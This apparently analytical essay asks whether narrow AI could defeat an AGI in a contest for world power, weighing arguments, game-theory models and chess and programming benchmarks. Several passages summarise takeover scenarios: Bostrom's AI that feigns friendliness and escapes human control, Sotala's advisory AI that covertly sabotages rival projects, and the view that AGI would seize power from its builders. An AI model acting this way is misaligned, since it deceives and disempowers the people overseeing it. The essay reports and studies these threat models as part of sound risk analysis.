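# Could narrow AI be used to dominate an AGI in a contest for world power?

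## What exactly is being claimed?

Narrow AI does one task, or a bounded family of tasks, and does not learn new kinds of task by itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Writers on AI and international power often assume that an AGI would give its holder a commanding lead over anyone who had only narrow AI. The strong form of this claim is that an actor with only narrow AI cannot beat an actor that has, or is, an AGI in a struggle for world power.

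No one has used narrow AI against an AGI in a contest for world power. The question has to be judged from arguments, some modelling, and measured results from much smaller encounters. Much of the disagreement also comes from people using the same words for different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

### The terms

Narrow AI can do only a limited range of tasks, but it can be very good at them. A standard example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is extremely good at that task and does nothing else. A top chess program can only play chess, but it makes moves that no human could predict. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, engineers could probably devise a way to score performance and train a narrow system to beat people at it.

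There is no agreed example of AGI or of superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The candidate for AGI that people argued about most in the autumn of 2026 was GPT-6 Astra, a model from the American company OpenAI. Aguirre suggests picturing superintelligence as, at a minimum, a large number of AGIs, each more capable than the top human expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating very well. The difference in level matters a great deal here because the other side could hire people with roughly the abilities of a human-level AGI, but nobody equal to a superintelligence. Even a human-level AGI has the advantage that its owner can copy it.

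In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry, adds that whether a lead is decisive depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and people still disagree about whether it could have dominated the world. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory and army.

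The researcher Kaj Sotala introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for an advantage that is less than a decisive one. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, defines it as a level of advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". One example is an AGI that acts too early, on a plan that kills hundreds of millions of people. In the book chapter behind that post, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), he argues that it may be unwise to study only total domination. The term can also cover a lead that lets one actor force large concessions from a rival. So even if narrow AI cannot bring a decisive advantage, it might still bring a major one.

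### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre points out that "human-level" is a poor measure because humans differ widely at any given task, and a machine may be far better than them at one skill and far worse at another. He prefers to read AGI as "Autonomous General Intelligence", the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks).

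Many systems have one or two of these. AlphaFold has intelligence in its own field. A self-flying racing drone also has autonomy, but not generality. The chatbots of 2024 were fairly general and fairly intelligent but needed a person to check them and tell them what to do next, partly because they weren't reliable enough. Aguirre calculates that a job of twenty steps, all of which must go right, needs about 97 per cent reliability at each step to succeed half the time.

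Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that only humans combined all three properties at a high level, and he thinks the combination is what makes them so effective. If he is right, an actor's narrow AI systems may lack breadth and may also need people, who are slow, to connect one step to the next. However, his "full" AGI must do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can. Under his definition, the narrow-AI actor therefore faces a much stronger opponent than under the ordinary, human-level definition.

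### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the claim runs as follows.

1. Actors contest world power in many fields at once, among them weapons, computer security, industry, science, persuasion and diplomacy.
2. An AGI is competent in all of these fields and can become competent in new ones as they appear.
3. No narrow system is competent in all of them, and nobody can combine narrow systems into something that is.
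4. The narrow-AI actor therefore faces a capability gap, a difference in what the two sides can do over all the fields that matter, and loses.

Premise 1 is doubtful if a lead in a single field could decide the whole contest, as advocates of a narrow-AI route to world power believe. Premise 2 raises the question of why general intelligence would win, and the closest test of the premise is the record of encounters between specialised and general systems. Premise 3 depends on whether a combination of narrow systems could match an AGI. The main proposal that it could is Eric Drexler's "AI services", many task-focused systems that together cover a wide range of work.

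Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without further assumptions. The premises leave out the people who use narrow AI. A narrow-AI actor is a state, firm or group whose members already have human general intelligence, so the comparison is between people with narrow AI and an AGI. The argument must therefore assume that people cannot supply the missing generality well enough or fast enough. It must also assume that more money, more computing power or an earlier start would not make up the difference.

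The argument has a second gap, because being competent in every field does not guarantee winning. A human-level AGI is by definition about as good as a capable person, so a specialised system that beats people in some field would presumably beat the AGI there too. The AGI's advantage would lie in fields for which nobody has built a specialised system, and in noticing when such a field opens up. It could also use specialised programs of its own, which weakens the objection somewhat. The objection mostly fails for a superintelligence, which would already be far ahead in nearly every field. The four steps are therefore much more convincing for a superintelligence than for a human-level AGI, and writers who switch between the two without saying so make the human-level case look stronger than it is.

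### Three aims and two kinds of opponent

"Dominating" an AGI actor means gaining lasting control over what it can do. This is the hardest aim a narrow-AI actor could have, and achieving it against a well-armed opponent would require something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

Preventing an AGI from being built is a different task, because the opponents are still laboratories and governments. Aguirre wants to do this through hard caps on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI systems, which he thinks governments could enforce because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Success would provide little evidence about who would win against a finished AGI, but it would let an actor with narrow AI hold on to power without ever facing the opponent that premise 2 describes.

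A side may aim only to avoid being dominated. It then has only to make conquest fail or not be worth the attempt, and the difficulty of gaining complete control helps it. It may be that neither side can subdue the other. The claim that narrow AI cannot beat an AGI is therefore compatible with the claim that an AGI cannot beat a country defended by narrow AI, although people often treat evidence for one as evidence against the other. Aguirre, who opposes building AGI, expects secure AI tools to be "a true source of defense as well as national power", but this is a hope about defence that he offers without a test against an AGI.

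The opponent matters as much as the aim. An "AGI actor" may be a group of people who command an AGI, or it may be an AGI acting for itself. A group of people has a territory, a budget and perhaps an army, and its rivals can bargain with it, threaten it or recruit its staff. An AGI outside human control would probably start with few resources and would have to obtain electricity, chips and physical labour. It would also have no human leaders to bribe or frighten. It might not want world power, either. Sotala points out that an AGI might turn on its creators only to gain a position from which it can act more freely and defeat takeover attempts by other, more powerful AGIs.

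Aguirre doubts that the two cases would stay distinct for long. He distinguishes obedient systems, which do what their user wants, from sovereign ones, which mainly follow their own goals, and he sees a tension in an agent being both highly autonomous and obedient. He thinks AGI would take power from the people who built it. If so, a government could use AGI to defeat a rival that has narrow AI, then lose power to the AGI. Nobody has yet observed systems in that position, and the prediction would be considerably weaker if developers found a reliable way to keep capable agents obedient.

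### Is there a line between narrow and general?

All of this assumes that narrow AI and AGI are different kinds of thing. In *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025), Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues that the literature gives no sound basis for the division. If he is right, the claim about the contest is unclear, because nobody could say which side had the AGI. Tess Malone writes in a summary of the article that each field should have its own AI rules instead of one giant AI law, with doctors regulating medical AI, for example. She also says that AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own. That is an objection to the idea of an AGI that fights for itself, and it would stand even if the line between narrow and general AI were sharp.

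Other critics agree that the concept is loose. An essay in Tech Policy Press describes AGI as a thought exercise that distracts from better-defined goals. It cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77 per cent of the experts gave higher priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than to pursuing AGI directly. The poll is evidence about researchers' priorities, and someone with those priorities can still believe that the difference between AlphaFold and an AGI is real.

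The usual reply to Mueller's objection is that generality comes in degrees. Aguirre sorts systems into grades, which he says mark points along continuous spectra. His examples date from March 2025, and later models have passed several of them.

| Aguirre's grade | What such a system does | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | One task or family of tasks, with no transfer to others | AlphaFold, chess programs |
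| General-purpose AI | Various tasks, including some outside its training | GPT-4, Claude |
| Human-competitive ("weak" AGI) | Tasks at average human level, sometimes better | o1, Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive ("partial" AGI) | Most tasks at expert level, with limited autonomy | Possibly o3 with added tools, in mathematics, programming and some sciences |
| Full AGI | Roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, autonomously | None |
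| Superintelligence | Far more than human experts can do together | None |

The reply keeps the distinction but changes the claim. If generality is a matter of degree, "cannot" is hard to defend, because there would have to be some degree of generality at which the outcome changes, and nobody has identified it. That leaves the more plausible but much weaker claim that, other things being equal, the side whose systems cover more fields has the advantage.

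The table also shows a large middle ground that the phrase "narrow AI against AGI" leaves out. Aguirre thinks it is misleading to call language models narrow just because developers train them to predict words, since predicting text well takes many different abilities. Even his "Tool AI", which he recommends as the safe alternative to AGI, includes a general-purpose model alongside narrow ones, with guaranteed human control over the whole system. A strictly narrow-AI actor could not use any of the general-purpose models now on sale. Few governments or companies would choose that, so arguments about "narrow AI" are often about fairly general tools.

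### Who calls the systems of late 2026 AGI?

Several well-placed people say that large language models already qualify as AGI. A commentary in *Nature* argued that nobody demands perfection of a human before granting that person general intelligence, and that the models show enough breadth and depth by the same standard. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, February 2026) objects that this argument rests on functionalism, the theory that consistently behaving in the right way counts as having a mind. That objection matters less in a contest for power than in philosophy, because a rival has to deal with what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it.

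In September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". Both have a stake in whether AGI has arrived. Kanchwala reports in *'AGI Has Arrived'* that Huang's post also pointed to the Nvidia hardware used to train Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or named a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

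The AGI Society then compared the claims with Astra's published results. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which the system must work out the rules and the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. The organisers, ARC Prize, warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. On AutomationBench, OpenAI reported a score of 41.4 per cent. The Society also noted that OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a different and more capable internal model, and that abilities spread over several systems are not all abilities of Astra.

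In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes testing Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2. He counts a system as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and he judges that Fable "almost" meets that standard. From a single request, Fable worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it. It also produced a research paper he rated better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, though the paper ran to 182 pages and was not publishable as it stood. It planned a plausible business, but Mollick stopped that experiment before learning whether the model could run it. His definition leaves out the physical world and dealings with other people, so a system could meet it and still be weak in much of what decides a war or an alliance.

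Others expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it might be two or three years away, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). His standard is stricter than Mollick's. 程浅's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026) explains that Hassabis wants the full range of human cognition and original thought. He proposed testing for it by giving a system only the science known before 1901 and seeing whether it can derive Einstein's 1905 papers. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, still calls AGI the laboratory's guiding ambition and concedes that nobody agrees on a definition.

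In late November the argument moved on to superintelligence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematics. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, though El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, which most seventeen-year-olds learn to do with about twenty hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old.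 NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) records the exchange.

The proof is strong evidence of superhuman ability, but only in one field and with human help. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. LeCun's examples concern breadth, which premise 2 requires. By the human-level definition, the leading models are close to AGI in work done on a computer but well short of it in physical tasks. Nobody has shown that any of them is competent in every field in which states compete for power.

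## Why would general intelligence win?

Even if an AGI were competent in every field in which states compete, its side would still need a way to turn that breadth into victory, since a rival might be as good or better in several of those fields. Writers on the subject suggest five ways. The general side can choose where to fight, adapt when the situation changes, invent new fields of contest, combine moves in different fields into one plan, and build any narrow system that its rival has. These mechanisms rest on different assumptions, so one can fail while the others hold. The AGI actor here is a government or company that commands an AGI, except where the AGI acts for itself.

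### Choosing where to fight

A defender who must guard many places is at a disadvantage against an attacker who needs to break into only one. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) uses the term "weakest-link network" for a set of targets that the defender must hold in full. After the IRA bombed Margaret Thatcher's hotel in Brighton and failed to kill her, it said "We only have to be lucky once", whereas she would have to be lucky every time. Kovenock and Roberson use this statement to illustrate the idea in another article.

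An AGI actor could attack a narrow-AI rival in areas the rival's programs don't cover. If the rival has excellent programs for air defence and code-breaking but none for detecting forged orders, the AGI actor can forge orders instead of attacking the air defences.

Suppose the narrow-AI actor has to hold 20 fields, has a 95 per cent chance of holding each, and loses the contest if it loses any one of them. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of holding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so it would probably lose despite being very strong in every field. The 95 per cent figure is invented, since nobody has measured anything of the kind, and the result depends heavily on the other assumptions.

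| Assumptions | Chance that the defender survives |
|---|---|
| 20 independent fields, 95% in each, one loss decisive | 36% |
| The same, but 99% in each field | 82% |
| One loss decisive; half the time the chance is 99% in every field, half the time 91% | 48% |
| One loss decisive; the defender holds all the fields or none | 95% |
| Independent fields, 95% in each; the defender can survive one loss | 74% |
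| Independent fields, 95% in each; the defender can survive two losses | 92% |
| Ten independent pairs of fields, 95% in each field; holding either field of a pair is enough | 98% |

Fields are correlated when one cause, such as the quality of a country's electronics, strengthens or weakens several of them at once. Positive correlation makes losses more likely to happen together, which helps a defender who cannot survive even one. It is less helpful to a defender who could have survived two or three separate losses, because the failures then come all at once. Correlation can also be negative, as when a defender strengthens one field by taking people and money from another. Such a defender may always have a weak field somewhere. If losses never coincide, a 5 per cent chance of losing each of twenty fields adds up to certain defeat for a defender who cannot survive one loss.

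The assumption that one loss is decisive is the most doubtful in a struggle for world power. The Soviet Union survived the Second World War despite heavy defeats, and a country that loses a propaganda contest may still have its nuclear submarines. Kovenock and Roberson call the opposite extreme a "best-shot network", which the defender keeps by holding any one of its targets. The table's last row combines the two kinds of network, and simple duplication alone raises the defender's chance of success from 36 to 98 per cent.

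The calculation also treats the 95 per cent as fixed, whereas real opponents decide how much effort to spend and where. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models an attacker who needs to win on only one front and a defender who needs to win on all of them. When there are many fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if defence is easier than attack on every front, and the defender sometimes gives up without a fight. In Kovenock and Roberson's model, where the larger force always wins a target, the attacker of a weakest-link network, which fails if any target falls, does best to strike at most one target, chosen at random.

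People behave much like this in the laboratory. Kovenock and Roberson report that attackers struck a single random target more than 80 per cent of the time when the larger force was certain to win. In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) found that players also tended to concentrate on one target when the smaller force had some chance of winning, although in theory they should have attacked every target.

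None of these models includes an AI. They give the advantage to whichever side needs only one success, and that could be a narrow-AI actor. The attacker must also know which field is weak. If it strikes one at random, it meets a 95 per cent defence, and it benefits from there being 20 fields only if it can find the weak one before it commits. An AGI might be good at finding it, but so might a narrow program built to search for weaknesses.

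The history of unequal wars gives another reason for doubt. The weaker side won nearly a third of 197 asymmetric conflicts between 1800 and 1998, according to an analysis by Ivan Arreguín-Toft cited in an essay from KKrVA, the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) argues that the best predictor of the outcome is how the two sides' strategies interact. According to the blog Farnam Street, the weaker side's success rate rose from 28.5 to 63.6 per cent when it refused to fight on the stronger side's terms. Weaker sides may have refused mainly where this was likely to work, so the strategy may not explain the whole difference. Still, people in these wars chose how to fight a more powerful side, and people using narrow AI could do the same.

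### Adapting when the situation changes

*Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, discusses a program that only trades shares, but so well that it makes trillions of dollars. One participant replies that the world would close the electronic markets rather than tolerate this, and make people buy shares in person and sign for them. That would make the program's only skill worthless, whereas an AGI that lost the same income could start on something else.

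Humans are the usual evidence for the power of adaptability. Bostrom opens his chapter on superpowers by claiming that humans dominate other animals because of a slightly expanded set of mental abilities. Another participant in the reading group points out that early humans spread over the whole planet and chimpanzees did not, which suggests a large advantage in adaptability. Stone tools, clothing and fire let people live in climates that their bodies were badly suited to.

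The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power, although the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. Other participants noted that human powers have grown enormously over the past 20,000 years without any matching change in the brain. They attributed much of this growth to language, writing and the knowledge that people accumulated with them. An AGI could start with much of that knowledge, so it wouldn't have to repeat the 20,000 years, but it would still need time to gather new knowledge about an opponent.

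Adaptability is decisive only if the AGI's opponent is a narrow system acting alone. The trading program has an owner, who still has the trillions after the markets close and can hire people, buy factories or pay for a different program. When the situation changes, the narrow-AI actor has to notice, decide what new system it needs, and build or buy it. The AGI actor's advantage is the time it saves on those steps. That could matter a great deal in an hour-long cyberattack but very little in a thirty-year rivalry.

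### Inventing new fields of contest

In the 1940s physicists created a new field of competition, the nuclear arms race, in which skill at building battleships was of little use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military invention, so that a country could open one such field after another. The paper compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. Nobody can train a narrow system for a field that does not exist yet, so the side with narrow AI would always be catching up.

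*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a lead of mere months could be decisive because AI might go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in that time. Both arguments concern superintelligence. Each copy of a human-level AGI would be about as inventive as a capable scientist, so its owner's advantage would depend on how many copies they could afford to run and on how many scientists the rival had.

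A superintelligence's inventions would still have to be turned into working weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions under which the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The jump in military capability must be extremely rapid, since other states could keep pace with gradual improvement. It must also destroy the ability of nuclear powers to threaten retaliation. An AGI actor that invents a better drone has made a useful advance but has not met either condition.

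Two other papers question whether a lead would be large enough or last long enough. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) points out that even an AI able to hack into a rival system needs time to gain full control of it, so its lead must last that long. It considers the early American lead in nuclear weapons too small for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that progress may be continuous, so that no single step in capability would bring dominance over everyone one step behind. It cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and concluded that states were unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. Their evidence comes from technologies that people had to learn to use, so it may be a poor guide to a superintelligence that did most of the engineering itself.

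The weaker side may have more reason than the stronger one to open new fields of competition. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) studies a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields and the larger force on each battlefield wins it. In this version, players can add battlefields before the fighting starts. When the difference in resources is large enough, only the weaker player adds battlefields, because doing so spreads the stronger player's forces more thinly.

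In that model, forces are equally useful on every battlefield, so it cannot represent a field in which one side has no competence, which is the case that worries people about AGI. The model does show that an outmatched actor with narrow AI would also have a motive to open new fronts, and its people could presumably think of some.

### Joining moves into one plan

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly good at improving itself and eventually does most of that work alone. It then draws up a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, escapes human control if necessary, and acts openly only when it is ready. The scenario moves from AI research to deception to force, and each stage makes the next one possible. A share-trading program and a hacking program might both be better than the AGI at their own tasks, but neither would work out that trading profits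 could pay for equipment the hacking program needs.

Sotala describes a version in which the AI doesn't escape. Google starts following a strategic AI's advice on product launches, which makes the company more powerful. The AI's suggestions become more questionable, and it writes hard-to-understand code that quietly sabotages other organisations' AI projects. Google becomes the dominant world power. At every stage the AI officially only gives advice, and people follow it because it has worked so far.

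Long plans are fragile, however. The EA Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a risk conjunctive if several conditions must all occur before disaster follows, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. In the 20-field calculation, the defender faces a disjunctive risk. An AGI actor's plan is conjunctive if it has 20 moves that must all succeed. If each move has an independent 95 per cent chance, the same arithmetic gives the whole plan only a 36 per cent chance of success.

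A good planner would prepare for failures. If the AGI could repeat each failed move once, with the same chance of success, the whole plan's chance of success would rise from 36 to 95 per cent. But a failed move may warn the opponent, who can then block the second attempt. The plan also has to be better than the rival's, and governments already have cabinets and general staffs to coordinate diplomacy, industry and war. A human-level AGI might do that work faster but not much better. A superintelligence could do it far better, though it would still have to act through the people and machines it had.

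### Building whatever the rival has

The fifth mechanism looks like a matter of logic. Engineers built the rival's narrow systems, and an AGI can do the work of capable engineers, so the AGI actor could build the same systems. It would then have every option its rival has, plus others. *Superintelligence 8* summarises a similar idea from Bostrom, that an AI with a few narrow skills might use them to produce more. For instance, an AI that was very good at AI research could build its own social skills.

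But the AGI actor needs more than know-how to match a rival's narrow systems. Suppose the rival finds submarines with a program trained on forty years of underwater recordings. An AGI might write an equally good program in an afternoon, but it couldn't train the program without the recordings. If the rival relies on a million cheap drones, the AGI actor needs factories to match them. If the rival's program monitors a telephone network from inside, the AGI actor needs access to that network. Even with data, factories and access, the AGI actor needs time, and the rival can use its existing systems in the meantime.

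Extra options can also leave a side worse off, but only if they provoke an opponent to react. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear power might see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its survival and strike the data centres or chip plants before the project was complete. The attack could use cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons.

Copying can also work in the other direction. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if developers cannot stop well-resourced thieves, competitors could catch up by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The thieves would need the skill to run and improve the model. A narrow-AI actor that managed this might avoid losing the contest, but it would no longer be relying on narrow AI alone.

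A rich state with an AGI could overcome most of these shortages eventually. Katzke and Futerman think that only well-resourced states that control AI laboratories, data centres and chip plants could build the first superintelligence. Such a state would already have much of the industry it needed to copy a rival's systems, though it might still lack private data or access to the rival's networks.

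An AGI acting alone is in a much worse position. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger list the opponents it would have to defeat to take over the world: its own creators, who may be able to switch it off, then nation states, other teams building AI, and any existing AIs. They criticise scenarios that pit a superintelligence against twentieth-century armies. States are adopting AI and cyber weapons, so the difference in power may be smaller, and the fight more violent, than those scenarios suggest.

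Turchin and Denkenberger also doubt that the first AGI would have long to prepare. They calculate that if a thousand teams reached AGI at random times within one year, the second would follow the first by about eight hours. They admit that most actual teams were working on narrow AI, so the gap could be far longer. They expect military projects that cooperate with people to have the advantage early on, because such projects can draw on an existing state.

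People might solve the problem for the AGI. Sotala lists reasons developers could release one voluntarily, including competitive pressure and confidence that it is safe, and they might even put it in charge of a large company. It would then have money, staff and buildings from the start. The fifth mechanism would be fairly strong again, but only while other people let the company operate.

### Bostrom's superpowers and Drexler's objection

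Bostrom reduces the fields that matter in a takeover to six "cognitive superpowers". These express the five mechanisms as specific abilities, and *Superintelligence 8* lists what an AI could do with each.

| Superpower | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving the AI's own intelligence |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support, influencing what people do, escaping human control |
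| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

An AI could be extremely good at all six and still have none of these superpowers. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that Bostrom requires an agent's ability to "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization". At most one agent can therefore hold a given superpower at a time. Drexler calls an ability that is enormous by present standards a "supercapability". He argues that superintelligence would bring supercapabilities, but that they become superpowers only if nobody else has anything comparable.

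A program that could break into any computer of 2014 would have a hacking supercapability. But if every important organisation had already used similar programs to find and repair its own weaknesses, the program might be unable to break into anything that mattered. Sotala similarly argues that the level of skill at which biological attack poses a major risk depends on the world's defences.

Drexler accepts that AI used for AI research could quickly open a large gap between the first and second contenders, and that strong superiority in the important tasks could then be decisive. His distinction shows that great ability alone does not prove dominance, but it doesn't settle how likely such a gap is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists the level of intelligence needed for a decisive strategic advantage as a research question.

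In some fields, the distinction favors a rival with strong narrow systems and no general one, but in others it helps little. If the rival's programs protect its networks and design its weapons at a superhuman level, the AGI actor has no superpower in hacking or technology research, however capable it is.

Strategising is harder for narrow systems to cover because it means deciding what to do across all the other fields. A rival with only narrow AI would have to rely on people for that. Intelligence amplification is dangerous because a side could use it to gain the other five capabilities. A rival that was safe against hacking and new weapons this year might not be safe next year unless its own systems kept improving.

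*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that an AI can be dangerous without being general if it surpasses humans in a few strategic domains. Winning requires more than being dangerous. But if superiority in a few domains were also enough to win, an actor with narrow AI might lead in them, and breadth would matter much less than the five mechanisms suggest.

If the rival's narrow systems don't cover an important field, the AGI actor must still exploit that gap before the rival's people can respond or recover from the loss. A human-level AGI might find such a gap but lack the means to win there. According to Bostrom, a full superintelligence would excel at all six tasks. To compete with it, the rival would need narrow systems that were superhuman in almost every field, and people who could direct them well against a far better strategist.

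## Who has won when specialised and general systems met?

Specialised programs still beat general ones at chess by an enormous margin, but general models have overtaken specialised systems in programming and mathematics contests. In Go, one program learned to beat a superhuman opponent even though it loses to most amateurs. These small contests are the closest we have to measured evidence on whether general systems beat specialised ones. Because the general systems involved are language models, most of them at or below human level in most fields, the results are relevant to a human-level AGI but are almost no guide to a superintelligence.

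### Fixed and open tasks

A task is fixed when its rules, permitted moves and measure of success stay the same. Chess is the standard example. Engineers can have a chess program play millions of practice games and score each one automatically.

A task is open when any of those things can change partway through, or when the participants have to decide what counts as success. A trade war is open because either government can bring in a new measure at any time and both may claim to have won.

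Many tasks are only partly predictable. A programming olympiad has fixed rules and automatic marking, and contestants can practise on thousands of similar problems. But the organisers set new problems, and contestants have to find a new method on the day.

### Chess

In 2025 the data-science platform Kaggle and Google DeepMind launched Game Arena, where general AI models play games against each other. In the first chess event, according to Chessdom, the models received only text and could not use tools, and no software checked whether their moves were legal. Each pair of models played at least 40 matches for the ranking, and OpenAI's o3 won a separate exhibition tournament. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings, well above the previous Gemini generation.

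No specialised chess program took part. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* acknowledges that every frontier model would "without a doubt" lose to Stockfish, the leading chess engine, and to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself.

Chess ratings can be used to measure the difference between specialised and general systems. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available game points. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested language models against weakened versions of the Dragon 1 engine and estimated a rating of about 758 for the best model, o3 on a low reasoning setting. That is slightly above the average human player and far below a master. The Aggregate Digest reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place on the LLM Chess leaderboard in the spring of 2026 with a rating of 1511, over 400 points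 above the previous leader.

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard that one developer maintains, listed higher ratings in mid-November 2026. Its top language model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was rated 2243, but after only 13 games, so its true rating could plausibly be anywhere from 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996 after 61 games. These are the ratings of good club players. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated as high as 2178 on this leaderboard but 1511 on LLM Chess, so ratings from different tests cannot be compared directly.

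The same leaderboard includes the engine Eubos, at a fixed rating of 2,357. It had won 63 games, drawn one and lost none, although some of its opponents may have been weak. Eubos is a modest engine. *Deep Research Report*, an unsigned web page and not a strong source, puts Stockfish 17.1 at 3,653 on a rating list for computer programs. That list uses a different scale from the leaderboard. If the scales matched, Gemini 4 Carbon would be about 1,400 points behind Stockfish and could expect roughly three points from ten thousand games. Even if the real gap were 500 points smaller, it could expect only about half a point from a hundred games.

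Reliability is part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra's first attempt at a move was legal 99.5 per cent of the time, while the engines on the leaderboard made no illegal moves. If Astra's errors are independent, it has about an 18 per cent chance of attempting at least one illegal move over 40 moves.

General models are improving quickly, however. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether models can find the single best move in each of 100 new positions. No frontier model reached 40 per cent when the test came out in December 2025. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64 per cent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The two best of five human players got 75 per cent on a sample somewhat harder than the full set. Epoch took the correct answers from Stockfish, a specialised chess engine that it treated as a better player than the general models.

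A general model can also gain a lot from specialised training. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models in *ChessArena*, and none could beat an engine set to amateur strength. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, specifically on chess, and it came close to much larger reasoning models. Several newer models are now rated above amateur-level engines, but none is near Stockfish.

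Kaggle's ban on tools makes the chess results less relevant to a contest for power, because an AGI actor in such a contest could run Stockfish. The ban is still a sensible rule for measuring a model's own reasoning.

Protein structure prediction is a less direct comparison. In 2020 AlphaFold won by a wide margin at CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, but its rivals were also specialised programs, not general models. A language model can run AlphaFold, as a biologist does. To replace it, the model would have to learn how a protein's sequence determines its shape, and skill at conversation or programming would help little with that.

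### Programming and mathematics

OpenAI compared a specialised system with a more general one in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It built the specialised system, o1-ioi, to enter the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The company made it by giving extra training on programming to o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering.

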